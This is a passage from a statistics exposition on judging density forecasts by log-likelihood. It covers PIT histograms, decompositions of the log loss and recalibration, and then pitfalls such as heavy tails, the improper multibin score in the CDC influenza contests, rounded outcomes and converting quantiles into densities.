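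If the forecast is the true conditional distribution, the outcome has a 10% chance of falling in its lowest tenth, a 10% chance of falling in the next, and so on. The PIT values are then uniform on [0, 1], and a histogram of them is flat apart from sampling noise. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) traces the idea back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933 and finds that 10 or 20 histogram bars are generally enough. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst can compute the PIT values from the same held-out forecasts used for the log scores.

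Departures from a flat histogram have recognisable shapes:

- A U shape usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, so too many outcomes land in their tails. For C, 41% of the PIT values are below 0.05 or above 0.95, where there should be 10%.
- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide. If a forecaster doubled the true spread, only 0.1% of the PIT values would be in those outer bands.
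- A tilt means that the forecasts are biased. If a forecaster issued N(X + 0.5, 1), which is too high, 22% of the PIT values would be below 0.1 and only 4% above 0.9.

Forecasts that average several models are often too wide, even if each model is calibrated. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ + e, where X₁, X₂ and e are independent standard normal variables. One forecaster sees X₁ and correctly issues N(X₁, 2), and another sees X₂ and correctly issues N(X₂, 2). The equal mixture of their densities has an average variance of 2.5, because the distance between the two centres adds to the variance of each component. The mean squared error of the mixture's centre is only 1.5, so the mixture is too wide and its PIT histogram has a hump.

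### From the histogram to nats

The PIT is more than a visual check, because its distribution determines how far the log loss is above the conditional entropy. Fix the input at x. An interval of outcomes of width dy corresponds to an interval of PIT values of width q(y|x) dy, since q is the slope of Q. The outcome lands there with probability p(y|x) dy. Dividing the probability by the width gives the density of the PIT at that input:

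r(u|x) = p(y|x)/q(y|x).

Taking the logarithm and averaging over outcomes turns the right-hand side into KL(p‖q). The left-hand side becomes the divergence of the PIT's distribution from the uniform one, whose density is 1. Hence, at every input,

KL(p‖q) = KL(r(u|x)‖uniform).

Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use this identity to calculate how much correcting a forecast can improve it. They trace the identity to a 2001 paper by Berkowitz, who first applied it to PIT values converted to a normal scale. Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, use Berkowitz's version to explain when each tool is appropriate. They recommend the PIT for judging whether a single model is adequate, because the analyst knows what distribution the PIT values should have even though p is unknown. They recommend the log-likelihood for comparing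 models, because the unknown p cancels out of the difference.

### Three parts of the log loss

The identity holds at one input, but an analyst with continuous inputs sees each x only once and can't estimate r(u|x) directly. A histogram of all the PIT values estimates their overall density r(u), which averages r(u|x) over the inputs. The logarithm splits accordingly:

ln r(u|x) = ln r(u) + ln [r(u|x)/r(u)].

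Averaged over outcomes and inputs, ln r(u) becomes the divergence of the overall PIT distribution from uniform, and the other logarithm becomes the mutual information between the PIT and X. Since the expected log loss is the conditional entropy plus the average divergence, it has three parts:

expected log loss = h(Y|X) + KL(r(u)‖uniform) + I(PIT;X).

No forecaster who sees only X can reduce h(Y|X). KL(r(u)‖uniform) is the overall miscalibration, which the forecaster can remove by applying the same correction to every forecast. I(PIT;X) is the information in the inputs that the forecaster didn't use or misused. If knowing the input helps to predict where in the forecast distribution the outcome will fall, the forecaster could have used that input better.

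| Forecast | h(Y\|X) | Overall miscalibration | Unused information | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: N(X, 1) | 1.419 | 0 | 0 | 1.419 |
| B: N(0, 2) | 1.419 | 0 | 0.347 | 1.766 |
| C: N(X, 0.25) | 1.419 | 0.807 | 0 | 2.226 |
| Wrong sign: N(−X, 1) | 1.419 | 1.195 | 0.805 | 3.419 |
| Two noise levels, one spread | 1.968 | 0.069 | 0.187 | 2.224 |

B's PIT values are exactly uniform overall, but their distribution depends on X. When X = 2, 57% of them are above 0.9. C's PIT values have the same distribution at every value of X, but that distribution is far from uniform.

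The forecaster with the wrong sign is adapted from an example by Gneiting and colleagues. It sees X but reverses its sign, and the resulting 0.805 nats of misused information is more than the 0.347 nats that X carries about Y. Even after the best single correction, its log loss would be 2.224 nats, which is still worse than B's.

The last row is the earlier case in which the forecaster uses a single spread for a quiet group and a noisy one. The PIT histogram is hump-shaped for the quiet group and U-shaped for the noisy one, and pooling the groups partly cancels these shapes. The pooled histogram therefore accounts for only 0.069 of the 0.255 nats the forecaster loses.

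The PIT values reveal at least part of the divergence, which the log score alone does not. If the overall miscalibration is 0.2 nats, the forecast is at least 0.2 nats worse than the best possible one. A forecast with a flat PIT histogram could still be far from the best possible one, because it could leave a lot of information unused.

Splitting the PIT values by an input, or by a rival's forecast, can uncover some of it. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster cross-calibrated if its PIT values are uniform whatever the other forecasters predict. Splitting A's PIT values by B's forecasts reveals no fault in A, because B's forecasts never change, but B's PIT values are clearly not uniform given A's forecasts.

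Such checks can need a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an existing test for yes-or-no events that sorts the events into 25 combinations of two forecasters' probabilities. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities passed in only 11% of simulations with 10,000 events and in 85% with a million. Comparing log losses needs much less data in the running example, where A and B are five standard errors apart after about 100 outcomes.

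In time series, the inputs include the past, so correlation between successive PIT values is also a sign of unused information. If the PIT values, converted to a normal scale, are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5 from one period to the next, the forecaster loses at least 0.144 nats.

### Recalibrating with one map

The single correction that removes overall miscalibration is the cumulative distribution R(u) of the PIT values. It replaces each predicted cumulative probability Q(y|x) with R(Q(y|x)), so the recalibrated density is r(Q(y|x)) × q(y|x), where r is the derivative of R. Where outcomes landed twice as often as predicted, the correction doubles the density.

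For C, R(u) = Φ(½Φ⁻¹(u)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Applying R doubles the standard deviation of each of C's forecasts, which turns them into A's forecasts and lowers the log loss by the full 0.807 nats. For B, R leaves every forecast unchanged.

Graziani, Rosner and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts*, proved that the gain from such a map doesn't require the PIT values to be independent, although earlier work had assumed it did. They also pointed out that the recalibrated forecast is generally not the true conditional distribution, however much data the forecaster has, because one map can't recover information specific to each case.

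They tested the method on an electronic circuit with chaotic behaviour, forecasting a voltage 0.8 milliseconds ahead. The original forecasts were too wide. A map fitted to 566 of them made the PIT histogram of the remaining 1,482 nearly flat. Recalibration raised the log score by about 0.6 bits, or 0.42 nats, per forecast, so the recalibrated forecasts placed about 1.5 times as much density on the outcomes.

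With limited data, the forecaster has to use an estimated map. If m(u) is its slope, which serves as an estimate of r(u), the expected gain is

KL(r‖uniform) − KL(r‖m).

The estimate can therefore make forecasts worse when there is little miscalibration to remove. Suppose an analyst draws a 20-bar histogram of a perfectly calibrated forecaster's PIT values. The histogram has 19 free bar heights, so by the r/(2n) rule it will appear to offer a gain of about 0.048 nats with 200 values and 0.010 with 1,000. Using it to recalibrate new forecasts would on average worsen them by about the same amount. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* similarly warns that splitting a sample's average score into parts makes recalibration look more promising than it is.

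The recalibration map is estimated from data, so the analyst should fit it using only the training set in each fold of cross-validation. One way is to hold out part of that training set, compute PIT values on the held-out part, and fit the map to those values.

### Why a flat histogram is not enough

B's uniform PIT values show that a forecaster can be calibrated and still of little use. Gneiting and colleagues showed this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes that has the same structure as the running example. Their "ideal" forecaster is A and their "climatological" forecaster is B. Their "unfocused" forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(X, 1) and either N(X + 1, 1) or N(X − 1, 1), chosen by a coin toss. The fourth forecaster, based on an example by Hamill, issues N(X + 0.5, 1), N(X − 0.5, 1) or N(X, 1.69), chosen at random.

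| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (A) | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Climatological (B) | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 |

The PIT histograms of all four forecasters look flat, even though every forecast from Hamill's forecaster has the wrong centre or spread. Forecasts that are too low on some occasions offset forecasts that are too high on others. Log loss separates the ideal forecaster from the rest because it compares each outcome with the density issued on that occasion.

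Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, regardless of the outcomes, so narrower intervals mean sharper forecasts. Sharpness alone does not make forecasts good: C's 90% intervals are half as wide as A's but contain only 59% of the outcomes.

A uniform overall PIT is too weak a constraint for this principle. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that satisfy it but are sharper than the true distributions. Suppose the outcome is normal with mean zero, and its standard deviation is 1 on half of the occasions and 0.25 on the other half. The forecaster knows which kind of occasion it is, and issues an equal mixture of mean-zero normal densities with standard deviations 1 and 0.5 on the noisier occasions, and 0.5 and 0.25 on the quieter ones. The PIT values are exactly uniform overall,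 and the average variance of the forecasts is 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions. Maximising sharpness subject to a flat PIT histogram would therefore favour these forecasts over the true distributions, even though their expected log loss is about 0.093 nats higher.

The principle works under a stricter kind of calibration, in which outcomes follow the density q whenever a forecaster issues q. The expected log loss is then the average entropy of the forecasts, which is 1.419 nats for A and 1.766 for B. Among forecasters who meet this condition, the one with the lowest expected log loss is the sharpest, as measured by entropy.

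Some researchers don't accept sharpness as a separate criterion; Strähl and Ziegel cite Mitchell and Wallis as examples. Whether it is needed depends largely on how strong a form of calibration one requires. If the PIT values must be uniform at every input, only the true conditional density qualifies, so there are no competing forecasts to compare by sharpness. If they need only be uniform overall, B also qualifies, and the user needs another reason to prefer A.

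### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Meteorologists usually split a score in a different way. Bröcker proved the general version in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), which extends a known result for Brier's quadratic score to every strictly proper score. For log loss it is

expected log loss = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is the entropy of the climatological distribution, h(Y). The other two terms use the distribution of outcomes over all the occasions on which the forecaster issued the same density q. Resolution is the average divergence of this outcome distribution from the climatological one, so it measures how well the forecasts sort occasions into groups with different outcomes. Reliability is the average divergence of the outcome distribution from q, and lower values are better, despite the name.

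| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Resolution | Reliability | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.766 | 0.347 | 0 | 1.419 |
| B | 1.766 | 0 | 0 | 1.766 |
| C | 1.766 | 0.347 | 0.807 | 2.226 |
| Wrong sign | 1.766 | 0.347 | 2.000 | 3.419 |

*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) gives "sharpness" as another name for resolution, but the two can differ. A and C have the same resolution because both reveal X, but C is sharper.

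The forecaster with the wrong sign shows how reliability differs from overall miscalibration. Its reliability term is 2.000 nats, and its overall miscalibration is 1.195 nats. A user who noticed that high forecasts precede low outcomes could flip every forecast about zero and recover A's score. A single map on the PIT scale can't make that correction, because the correction depends on the forecast as well as the PIT. The 0.805-nat difference between reliability and overall miscalibration is the mutual information between the PIT and the forecast.

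*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves a general result that connects the two splits. It compares a forecast with the best one possible given less information, then compares that best forecast with the best one possible given more. If the issued forecast is the smaller body of information and X is the larger, the log loss is the sum of reliability, the information about Y that is in X but not in the forecast, and h(Y|X). For B these are 0, 0.347 and 1.419 nats. For the forecaster with the wrong sign they are 2.000, 0 and 1.419 nats. The second term is 0 because that forecaster's forecasts reveal X completely.

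The PIT version is easier to use with continuous forecasts because the overall PIT histogram needs only one number per outcome. Estimating reliability requires grouping similar forecasts, since a forecaster may never issue the same density twice.

### Exchange rates and inflation

Wu and Griffin tested recalibration on real forecasts with two kinds of map, a beta curve with two parameters and a more flexible spline with 13. Each kind had a static version, refitted periodically to all past PIT values, and two adaptive versions that updated as new outcomes arrived. Every map used only information from before the outcome it was scored on.

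The exchange-rate data were monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar from 1990 to 2020. The original forecasts came from a pool of 32 models, weighted by recent performance. These forecasts were already close to calibrated, and a standard test didn't reject uniformity of their PIT values for any currency. After recalibration, all the changes in log score that were significant at the 5% level were losses. The static spline lowered the log score by about 0.04 nats per month for the Canadian dollar and the Norwegian krone. The Japanese yen, whose PIT values were furthest from uniform, was the only currency for which most of the recalibration maps raised the log score, by at most 0.018 nats.

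Recalibration did more for a second set of forecasts, which combined the same models by a method called Bayesian predictive synthesis. Those forecasts were too wide, with 90% intervals that contained up to 96% of outcomes. An adaptive beta map significantly improved the log score for three currencies:

| Currency | Original pool | Synthesis | Synthesis after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro | 2.170 | 2.138 | 2.189 |
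| Japanese yen | 2.198 | 2.180 | 2.231 |
| Swiss franc | 2.100 | 2.084 | 2.127 |

These are mean log-likelihoods over the same months, so higher is better. The synthesis scored worse than the original pool before recalibration and better afterwards. Choosing by raw scores would have meant rejecting the synthesis, even though a simple correction made it the better method. The gains didn't extend to every currency, and an adaptive spline lowered the synthesis's score for the New Zealand dollar by 0.038 nats.

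For quarterly US inflation, a pool of four models tended to predict values that were too high, and it clearly failed the tests of uniformity. All six maps corrected this, but the largest gain in log score, 0.032 nats per quarter from the static beta map, wasn't statistically significant. The static spline lowered the score by 0.045 nats, also not significantly. By the r/(2n) rule, estimating the spline's 13 parameters from at most 150 PIT values loses at least 0.043 nats, compared with 0.007 for the beta map's two parameters.

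The recalibrated inflation forecasts also still had correlated PIT values, so they left some information from past quarters unused even after the histogram was flattened, as one would expect from the three-part split. On a later stretch of 100 quarters, where the test no longer detected any departure from uniformity, the static spline significantly lowered the pool's log score, by 0.133 nats.

Adaptive maps help when the miscalibration changes over time. In one of Wu and Griffin's simulations, the models alternated between close agreement and wide disagreement, which changed the spread of the pool. The histogram for the whole period still stayed close to flat. Static maps raised the log score by 0.025 to 0.040 nats per period, and adaptive maps raised it by 0.11 to 0.14. When the miscalibration was constant, adaptive maps scored about 0.02 nats worse than static ones because they kept adjusting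 to noise.

Together, the results support recalibrating when the PIT values are clearly not uniform, starting with a map that has few parameters. They give little reason to recalibrate a forecast that already passes the tests.

### Stating a belief and winning a round

Log-likelihood rewards calibrated uncertainty only in expectation. Because the score is strictly proper, a forecaster in a tournament like the one Waghmare and Ziegel describe minimises their expected penalty by stating the distribution they believe in. A forecaster who thinks the standard deviation is 1 but states 0.5 should expect a penalty 0.807 nats higher than if they had stated 1.

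If C sincerely but wrongly believes that the noise has a variance of 0.25, it expects a log loss of 0.726 nats, the entropy of its own forecast, but gets 2.226 nats. A realised log loss far above the average entropy of the forecasts is a sign of overconfidence, and a forecaster can check for this without knowing the true density.

On a single outcome, an overconfident forecaster (C) often scores higher than a calibrated one (A). This happens whenever the error e is smaller than 0.68 in size, which is 50.3% of the time, so counting the outcomes on which each forecaster scores higher would rank C ahead of A. But C never outscores A by more than 0.69 nats, while it scores 5.3 nats lower than A when the error is 2. C's average score is higher than A's about 9% of the time over 10 outcomes, and about 0.5% of the time over 30.

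Forecasts that score better on average can still score much worse on individual outcomes. In Graziani and colleagues' circuit experiment, the recalibrated forecasts were narrower than the originals and usually scored better. But on a few outcomes in the tails, they assigned about a fifth of the original density and scored about 2.3 bits lower.

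## When does a high log-likelihood mislead?

One badly missed outcome can outweigh a thousand good forecasts because the logarithm of a density has no lower limit. Densities also have no upper limit, so a forecaster can score well because of a quirk in how the data were recorded or the forecast was converted.

### One outcome far from the forecast

An outcome z standard deviations from the centre of a normal forecast lowers the log-likelihood by z²/2 nats compared with an outcome at the centre. The difference is 2 nats at two standard deviations, 12.5 at five and 50 at ten. A single outcome to which the forecast gave zero density makes the mean log-likelihood minus infinity, however good the other forecasts were.

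Suppose model P's log loss is 0.03 nats lower than model Q's on each of 999 outcomes. The last outcome lies ten standard deviations from the mean of P's normal forecast, which has a standard deviation of 1, so P's log loss on it is 50.9 nats. Q's forecast has heavier tails, and its log loss on that outcome is only 8 nats. Averaged over all 1,000 outcomes, Q's log loss is 0.013 nats lower than P's.

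Whether this ranking is misleading depends on whether the outcome was recorded correctly. If it was, P had put the chance of anything so extreme at less than one in 10²², and anyone who relies on P's tails needs to know that. If someone misplaced a decimal point, the ranking reflects that error. The mean is the same in both cases, so an analyst should look at the largest individual losses before trusting it. The analyst should drop an outcome only on evidence that the record is wrong, and should then drop it for every model.

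### Heavy tails and kernel bandwidths

Extreme outcomes do more damage when the log score also chooses a model's settings. A kernel density estimate places a small bump, the kernel, on each of n observations and averages the bumps:

q(y) = (1/(nh)) Σ K((y − yᵢ)/h).

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. *Kernel Density Estimation-Based Markov Models with Hidden State* (2018) explains that maximising the likelihood of the observations that the bumps are centred on would shrink h to zero, so analysts usually choose h by leave-one-out cross-validation, which drops an observation's own bump before scoring it.

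Choosing a kernel density estimate's bandwidth by cross-validated log-likelihood can make the bandwidth far too large when the data are heavy-tailed. Hall (1987), in *On Kullback-Leibler Loss and Density Estimation*, showed that Kullback–Leibler loss depends heavily on the tails of both the kernel and the true density. Merchant, Hart and Choi (2020), in *Use of Cross-validation Bayes Factors to Test Equality of Two Densities*, describe Hall's example of a normal kernel and data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance. In this example, the estimate's expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is infinite, and the cross-validated bandwidth grows without limit as data accumulate.

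A rough calculation shows why. In 1,000 draws from a standard Cauchy distribution, about half fall between −1 and 1, but the most extreme might be 300 units from its nearest neighbour. If h is 0.3, that draw is 1,000 bandwidths from any other, and leaving it out costs 500,000 nats, or 500 per observation. A wider kernel reduces this cost but blurs the other draws. For a large h and a gap of d, the mean log loss is roughly

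constant + ln h + d²/(2nh²),

which is lowest at h = d/√n, or 9.5 here. At that bandwidth the estimate is almost flat across the interval that contains half the data. In Cauchy samples d grows in proportion to n, so the chosen bandwidth grows like √n when it should shrink.

Kernels that are exactly zero beyond one bandwidth have a related problem, because a left-out observation gets zero density unless another observation lies within one bandwidth of it. The bandwidth must therefore be at least as large as the widest gap between any observation and its nearest neighbour. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gap between the two largest observations averages 1 at every sample size, so the bandwidth does not shrink to zero as the sample grows. Broniatowski, Deheuvels and Devroye (1989), in *On the Relationship Between Stability of Extreme Order Statistics and Convergence*, proved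 that, under mild conditions, the estimate converges to the true density if and only if the sample's extremes settle around predictable values. Normal data meet this condition, but the error shrinks more slowly than any power of the sample size. In *On the use of compactly supported density estimates in problems of discrimination* (1987), Hall warned against such kernels because they can lead to infinite loss.

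Hall's remedy was a kernel with heavier tails, proportional to exp[−½(ln(1 + |z|))²]. Its log density is 24 nats lower at 1,000 bandwidths from the centre than at the centre, compared with 500,000 nats lower for the normal kernel. With Hall's kernel, the cross-validated bandwidth for Cauchy data approaches the one that minimises the expected divergence. However, the kernel loses some efficiency on well-behaved data. In simulations by Merchant and colleagues, the normal kernel gave somewhat more stable results when the tails were light.

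*Robust Likelihood Cross-Validation for Kernel Density Estimation* (Wu, 2019) changes the score instead of the kernel. It replaces the logarithm with a straight line below a threshold density, so the method gradually becomes least-squares cross-validation for extreme observations. *Large Sample Optimality of Least Squares Cross-Validation in Density Estimation* (Hall, 1983) had shown that least-squares cross-validation avoids the pathological behaviour under conditions only slightly stricter than a finite variance.

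*rlcp*, a guide to software for Wu's robust likelihood cross-validation, compares the method with ordinary likelihood cross-validation on 300 draws from a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail. The ordinary method gave a bandwidth of 0.381, and the fitted density badly missed the peak. The robust method gave a bandwidth of 0.155 and cut the squared error of the fitted density by almost two-thirds, though the curve was rougher. On eruption data from the Old Faithful geyser, which have no heavy tails, the two methods gave almost identical bandwidths.

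Likelihood cross-validation still works on many real data sets. Holmes, Gray and Isbell (2010), in *Fast kernel conditional density estimation*, used it to choose bandwidths for conditional densities. They acknowledged that it is sensitive to outliers but found that it "generally performs quite well".

### Broadening the forecast or flooring the score

A forecaster can protect any density from extreme losses by mixing in a small amount of a broad density g:

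q_ε(y|x) = (1 − ε) q(y|x) + ε g(y).

The mixture is still a density with total area 1. It raises the log loss by at most −ln(1 − ε) nats on any outcome, which is 0.010 when ε is 0.01. Suppose q is N(0, 1), g is N(0, 100) and the outcome is 10. The log loss falls from 50.9 nats to 8.3, so the mixture lowers the average log loss if outcomes this extreme occur more often than about once in 4,200. A normal g also has thin tails, so it only moves the problem to more extreme outcomes. A Cauchy density protects better against those because its tails are much heavier.

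If the forecaster does the mixing before issuing the forecast, the log score remains strictly proper, and the analyst scores q_ε. If a contest organiser mixes the forecasts afterwards, forecasters have a reason to issue something slightly sharper than they believe, so that the mixture matches their belief. With ε = 0.01 and a 50:50 forecast as g, someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% should report 70.2%. The distortion is small, and it disappears if the organiser asks forecasters to do their own mixing.

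The other common fix is to floor the score, for example by replacing every log score below −10 with −10. This keeps the mean finite without changing any forecast, but it removes any further penalty below the floor, and the score is no longer proper. Suppose a house price follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100,000 euros. The true density is at most 0.000004 per euro, so its logarithm is at most −12.4, and a forecaster who reports the true distribution always scores −10. A forecaster who reports the same mean but a standard deviation of 1,000 euros also scores −10 on most outcomes but scores higher on the few near the mean, and so has a higher expected score.

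The same floor does much less harm with probabilities than with densities. Forecasters gain by reporting a probability of zero only if they consider the event less likely than about 1 in 8,000. According to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, the influenza contests of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used this floor on the logarithms of probabilities. A second change to the score in those contests caused a larger problem.

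### The influenza contests

In the CDC's FluSight contests, teams forecast quantities such as the week when flu activity would peak, or the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness. They assigned a probability to each of a fixed set of bins, one week wide for timing and 0.1 percentage points wide for the percentage of visits. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* reports that the contests adopted the log score in 2014–15 and modified it before the 2015–16 season.

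The modified score gave credit for near misses. In 2015–16 it was the logarithm of the total probability in the observed bin and the bins on either side, as *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* describes. Later contests widened the tolerance for the share of visits to five bins on each side. In general, with d bins on each side,

multibin log score = ln (p₍y−d₎ + … + p₍y₎ + … + p₍y+d₎).

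Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, objected that this score isn't proper. The multibin score is the log of the total probability assigned to the observed bin and the d bins on either side. That total is 2d + 1 times the average probability of those bins, so the score equals the ordinary log score of a forecast blurred by this averaging, plus the constant ln(2d + 1). Forecasters do best when the blurred forecast matches their belief, which gives them an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than their belief.

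Suppose a forecaster thinks the peak is equally likely to come in week 3, 4 or 5. Reporting this belief gives an expected score of −0.270, while claiming to be certain of week 4 gives a score of 0, the highest possible, whichever of the three weeks the peak comes in. In another of Bracher's examples, the forecaster gives week 4 a probability of 1/3 and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 a probability of 1/6 each. The report with the highest expected score puts half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and none on week 4, the most likely week. Its expected score is −0.462, compared with −0.637 for reporting the forecaster's actual belief.

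Bracher then applied this strategy to the 2016–17 national forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a strong competitor. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets. For the share of visits one week ahead, the mean score rose from −0.30 to −0.19. But the altered forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, and Bracher thought they were unlikely to be useful to public health experts.

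Bracher doubted that any team had deliberately exploited the contest's score, but pointed out that a team could do so by accident if it used cross-validation to tune its model to that score. Some teams were less exposed to this risk. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports using the single-bin score, which is proper, to choose the weights of a combined forecast.

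The organisers knew that the multibin score was improper. They argued that it measured "accuracy of practical significance", since a forecast that misses by 0.1 percentage points is as useful to a health department as an exact one. The score was also less sensitive to later corrections of the data. They replied to Bracher by discussing which scores suit public health, but the contest switched to the single-bin score from the 2019–20 season. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to this exchange.

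Both sides raised valid concerns, and wider bins that don't overlap would have addressed much of each. If the organisers had fixed bins one percentage point wide in advance, small errors within a bin would not have lowered a forecast's score, and no forecaster could have expected to gain by misreporting a bin's probability. The drawback is that a forecast concentrated on 1.95% would get no credit for an outcome of 2.05% if the two values fell in different bins.

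### Rounded and repeated outcomes

A density forecast can also score too well. Suppose a thermometer records to the nearest 0.1 degree and forecaster A knows this. A could take the probability of each possible reading and concentrate it in a spike of width w centred on that reading, which would multiply the density there by 0.1/w. With w = 0.001, A's expected log loss falls from 1.42 nats to −3.19, and with w = 0.000001 it falls to −10.09. The score can improve without limit as w shrinks, even though the forecast contains no new information about the temperature.

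When outcomes are discrete, a continuous forecast can obtain an arbitrarily high log-likelihood by concentrating its probability in tiny intervals. Papers from a 2005 contest showed this, as Deshpande and colleagues recount. *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006) describes the contest, in which entrants made probabilistic predictions for several regression and classification tasks and the organisers scored both the point predictions and the distributions.

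When a density is used to forecast an outcome that takes only discrete values, h(Y|X) is minus infinity, so conditional entropy sets no upper limit on the mean log-likelihood. The same problem arises when only some outcomes fall on discrete values. If a tenth of days have exactly zero rainfall, a forecaster can put 10% of the probability in a narrow spike at zero. Each tenfold narrowing of that spike raises the mean log-likelihood by 0.23 nats.

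Cross-validation does not help either, because the same readings occur in both the training and the held-out data. A flexible model can learn where the spikes should go without any leakage between folds. For a kernel estimate, the chosen bandwidth is then too small, the opposite of the error with heavy tails. If every reading occurs at least twice, leaving one observation out still leaves a kernel centred on its value, and the score goes to infinity as the bandwidth shrinks to zero. In 1,000 normal readings with a standard deviation of 1, rounded to 0.1, a few values in the tails occur only once, which keeps the bandwidth above zero. A calculation like the one for the Cauchy draws still gives a bandwidth of only about 0.01, when a sensible one would be about 0.27.

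Some test data sets contain such outcomes. Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, compared methods on 39 data sets, mainly using a quadratic score of the density. TabPFN was otherwise the stronger model, but a network that assigns probabilities to bins beat it with 50 training cases on handwritten digits, whose labels take only a few values. On retail purchases, which cluster at particular amounts, the network was still ahead with 20,000 training cases. The clustering may matter to someone who forecasts purchases, but an analyst should know that it explains the network's lead.

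The remedy for rounding is to score the probability of the interval that the recorded value represents. If Q is the predicted cumulative probability and readings are d apart, the score is

ln [Q(y + d/2|x) − Q(y − d/2|x)].

The log of the probability given to an interval can never exceed zero, and rearranging probability within the interval doesn't change it. For X = 1 and a reading of 1.2, A gives the interval from 1.15 to 1.25 a probability of 0.039 and scores −3.24, with or without spikes. Subtracting ln 0.1, the log of the interval's width, converts this to the density scale and gives −0.94, A's original log score.

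Interval scoring requires the analyst to know how the data were rounded. People often round their own weight to the nearest 5 kilograms, while a clinic's scales record tenths, and a file that mixes the two may not have labels to distinguish them. For rainfall, analysts usually score the probability of a dry day as a probability and the amount on a wet day as a density, using the same method for every forecaster.

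When interval scoring isn't possible, a simple check can reveal spikes. A density that is level across an interval of width d can't exceed 1/d, so if readings are 0.1 apart, any log score above ln 10 = 2.30 comes from a density that is uneven within the interval.

### Samples, quantiles and bins

Many forecasting methods don't produce a density. A weather model may issue 100 simulated temperatures, and other methods issue quantiles or bin probabilities. Someone has to convert these into a density before computing a log score, so the score depends on the conversion as well as the forecast.

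Suppose 100 simulated values look like draws from N(0, 1), the largest is 2.5, and the outcome is 3. With a normal kernel and a bandwidth of 0.05, the outcome is ten bandwidths from the nearest draw, and its log-likelihood is about −52. With a bandwidth of 0.5, it is about −5. But a wide bandwidth can also worsen the score, because it adds its own variance to the forecast. With a very large number of draws, a bandwidth of 1 would turn N(0, 1) into N(0, 2) and raise the expected log loss by 0.097 nats.

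When a forecast is given as quantiles, its density is calculated from the differences between them. If the 50% and 50.5% quantiles are 10.00 and 10.02, the density between them is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. An error of 0.01 in one quantile could change the density to 0.17 or 0.50, and if the two quantiles coincide, the density becomes infinite. An error that barely affects the cumulative distribution can therefore change the log score by more than half a nat.

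Izbicki and Rodrigues found a case where converting a forecast to a density probably lowered its log-likelihood. The model TabICL outputs 199 quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, which they interpolated and differentiated to get a density. With 20,000 training cases, TabICL had the best average rank of all the methods, 1.7, by CRPS, which can be computed directly from quantiles. Its average rank by log-likelihood was 4.3. They suggest that the conversion added roughness, which penalised a good forecast. The quantiles also don't specify the shape of the outermost 1% of the distribution, so the score for the most extreme outcomes depends on the shape the analyst chooses there.

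Dividing each bin's probability by the bin's width gives a density, but analysts differ in how they spread that density across the bins. For TabPFN, Izbicki and Rodrigues placed these densities at the centres of the bins and drew straight lines between them. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, keep the density constant within each bin. Suppose two neighbouring bins of equal width have densities of 0.6 and 0.2. For an outcome in the first bin, just next to the edge it shares with the second, straight lines give a density of about 0.4 and constant densities give 0.6, so the same forecast's log-likelihood differs by 0.41 nats.

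Landsgesell and colleagues warn that a numerically unstable score can favour or penalise models inappropriately. For density-based scores, they smooth out the infinite densities that tied quantiles would produce.

An analyst should choose how to convert quantiles or samples into a density before looking at the held-out outcomes, and tune any bandwidth within the training folds. The log score then fairly measures the method together with its conversion, which is what a user who needs a density will get. It may understate the quality of the original quantiles or samples. If switching between two reasonable conversions reverses the ranking of two methods, the log-likelihoods don't support preferring either. Organisers who can set the rules in advance may prefer to ask for probabilities in fixed bins, which need no conversion but hide differences within a bin.

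### A better score with a worse posterior

When the exact posterior distribution of a model's parameters takes too long to compute, Bayesian analysts often use held-out log-likelihood to compare approximations to it. They assume that the approximation with the best score is closest to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues constructed examples in which this assumption fails.

The simplest example used 100 observations in which Y had mean x and a noise variance of 1 + ln(1 + eˣ), which increases with x. The fitted model was a straight line with the noise variance fixed at 1. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval of [0.63, 1.07] for the slope, whose true value was 1. As an accurate approximation to this posterior was made progressively wider, the log-likelihood on 10,000 held-out outcomes kept rising. The approximation with the highest score had a 95% interval of [−0.29, 1.99], which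 includes zero, so an analyst who trusted it could no longer conclude that x had any effect on Y.

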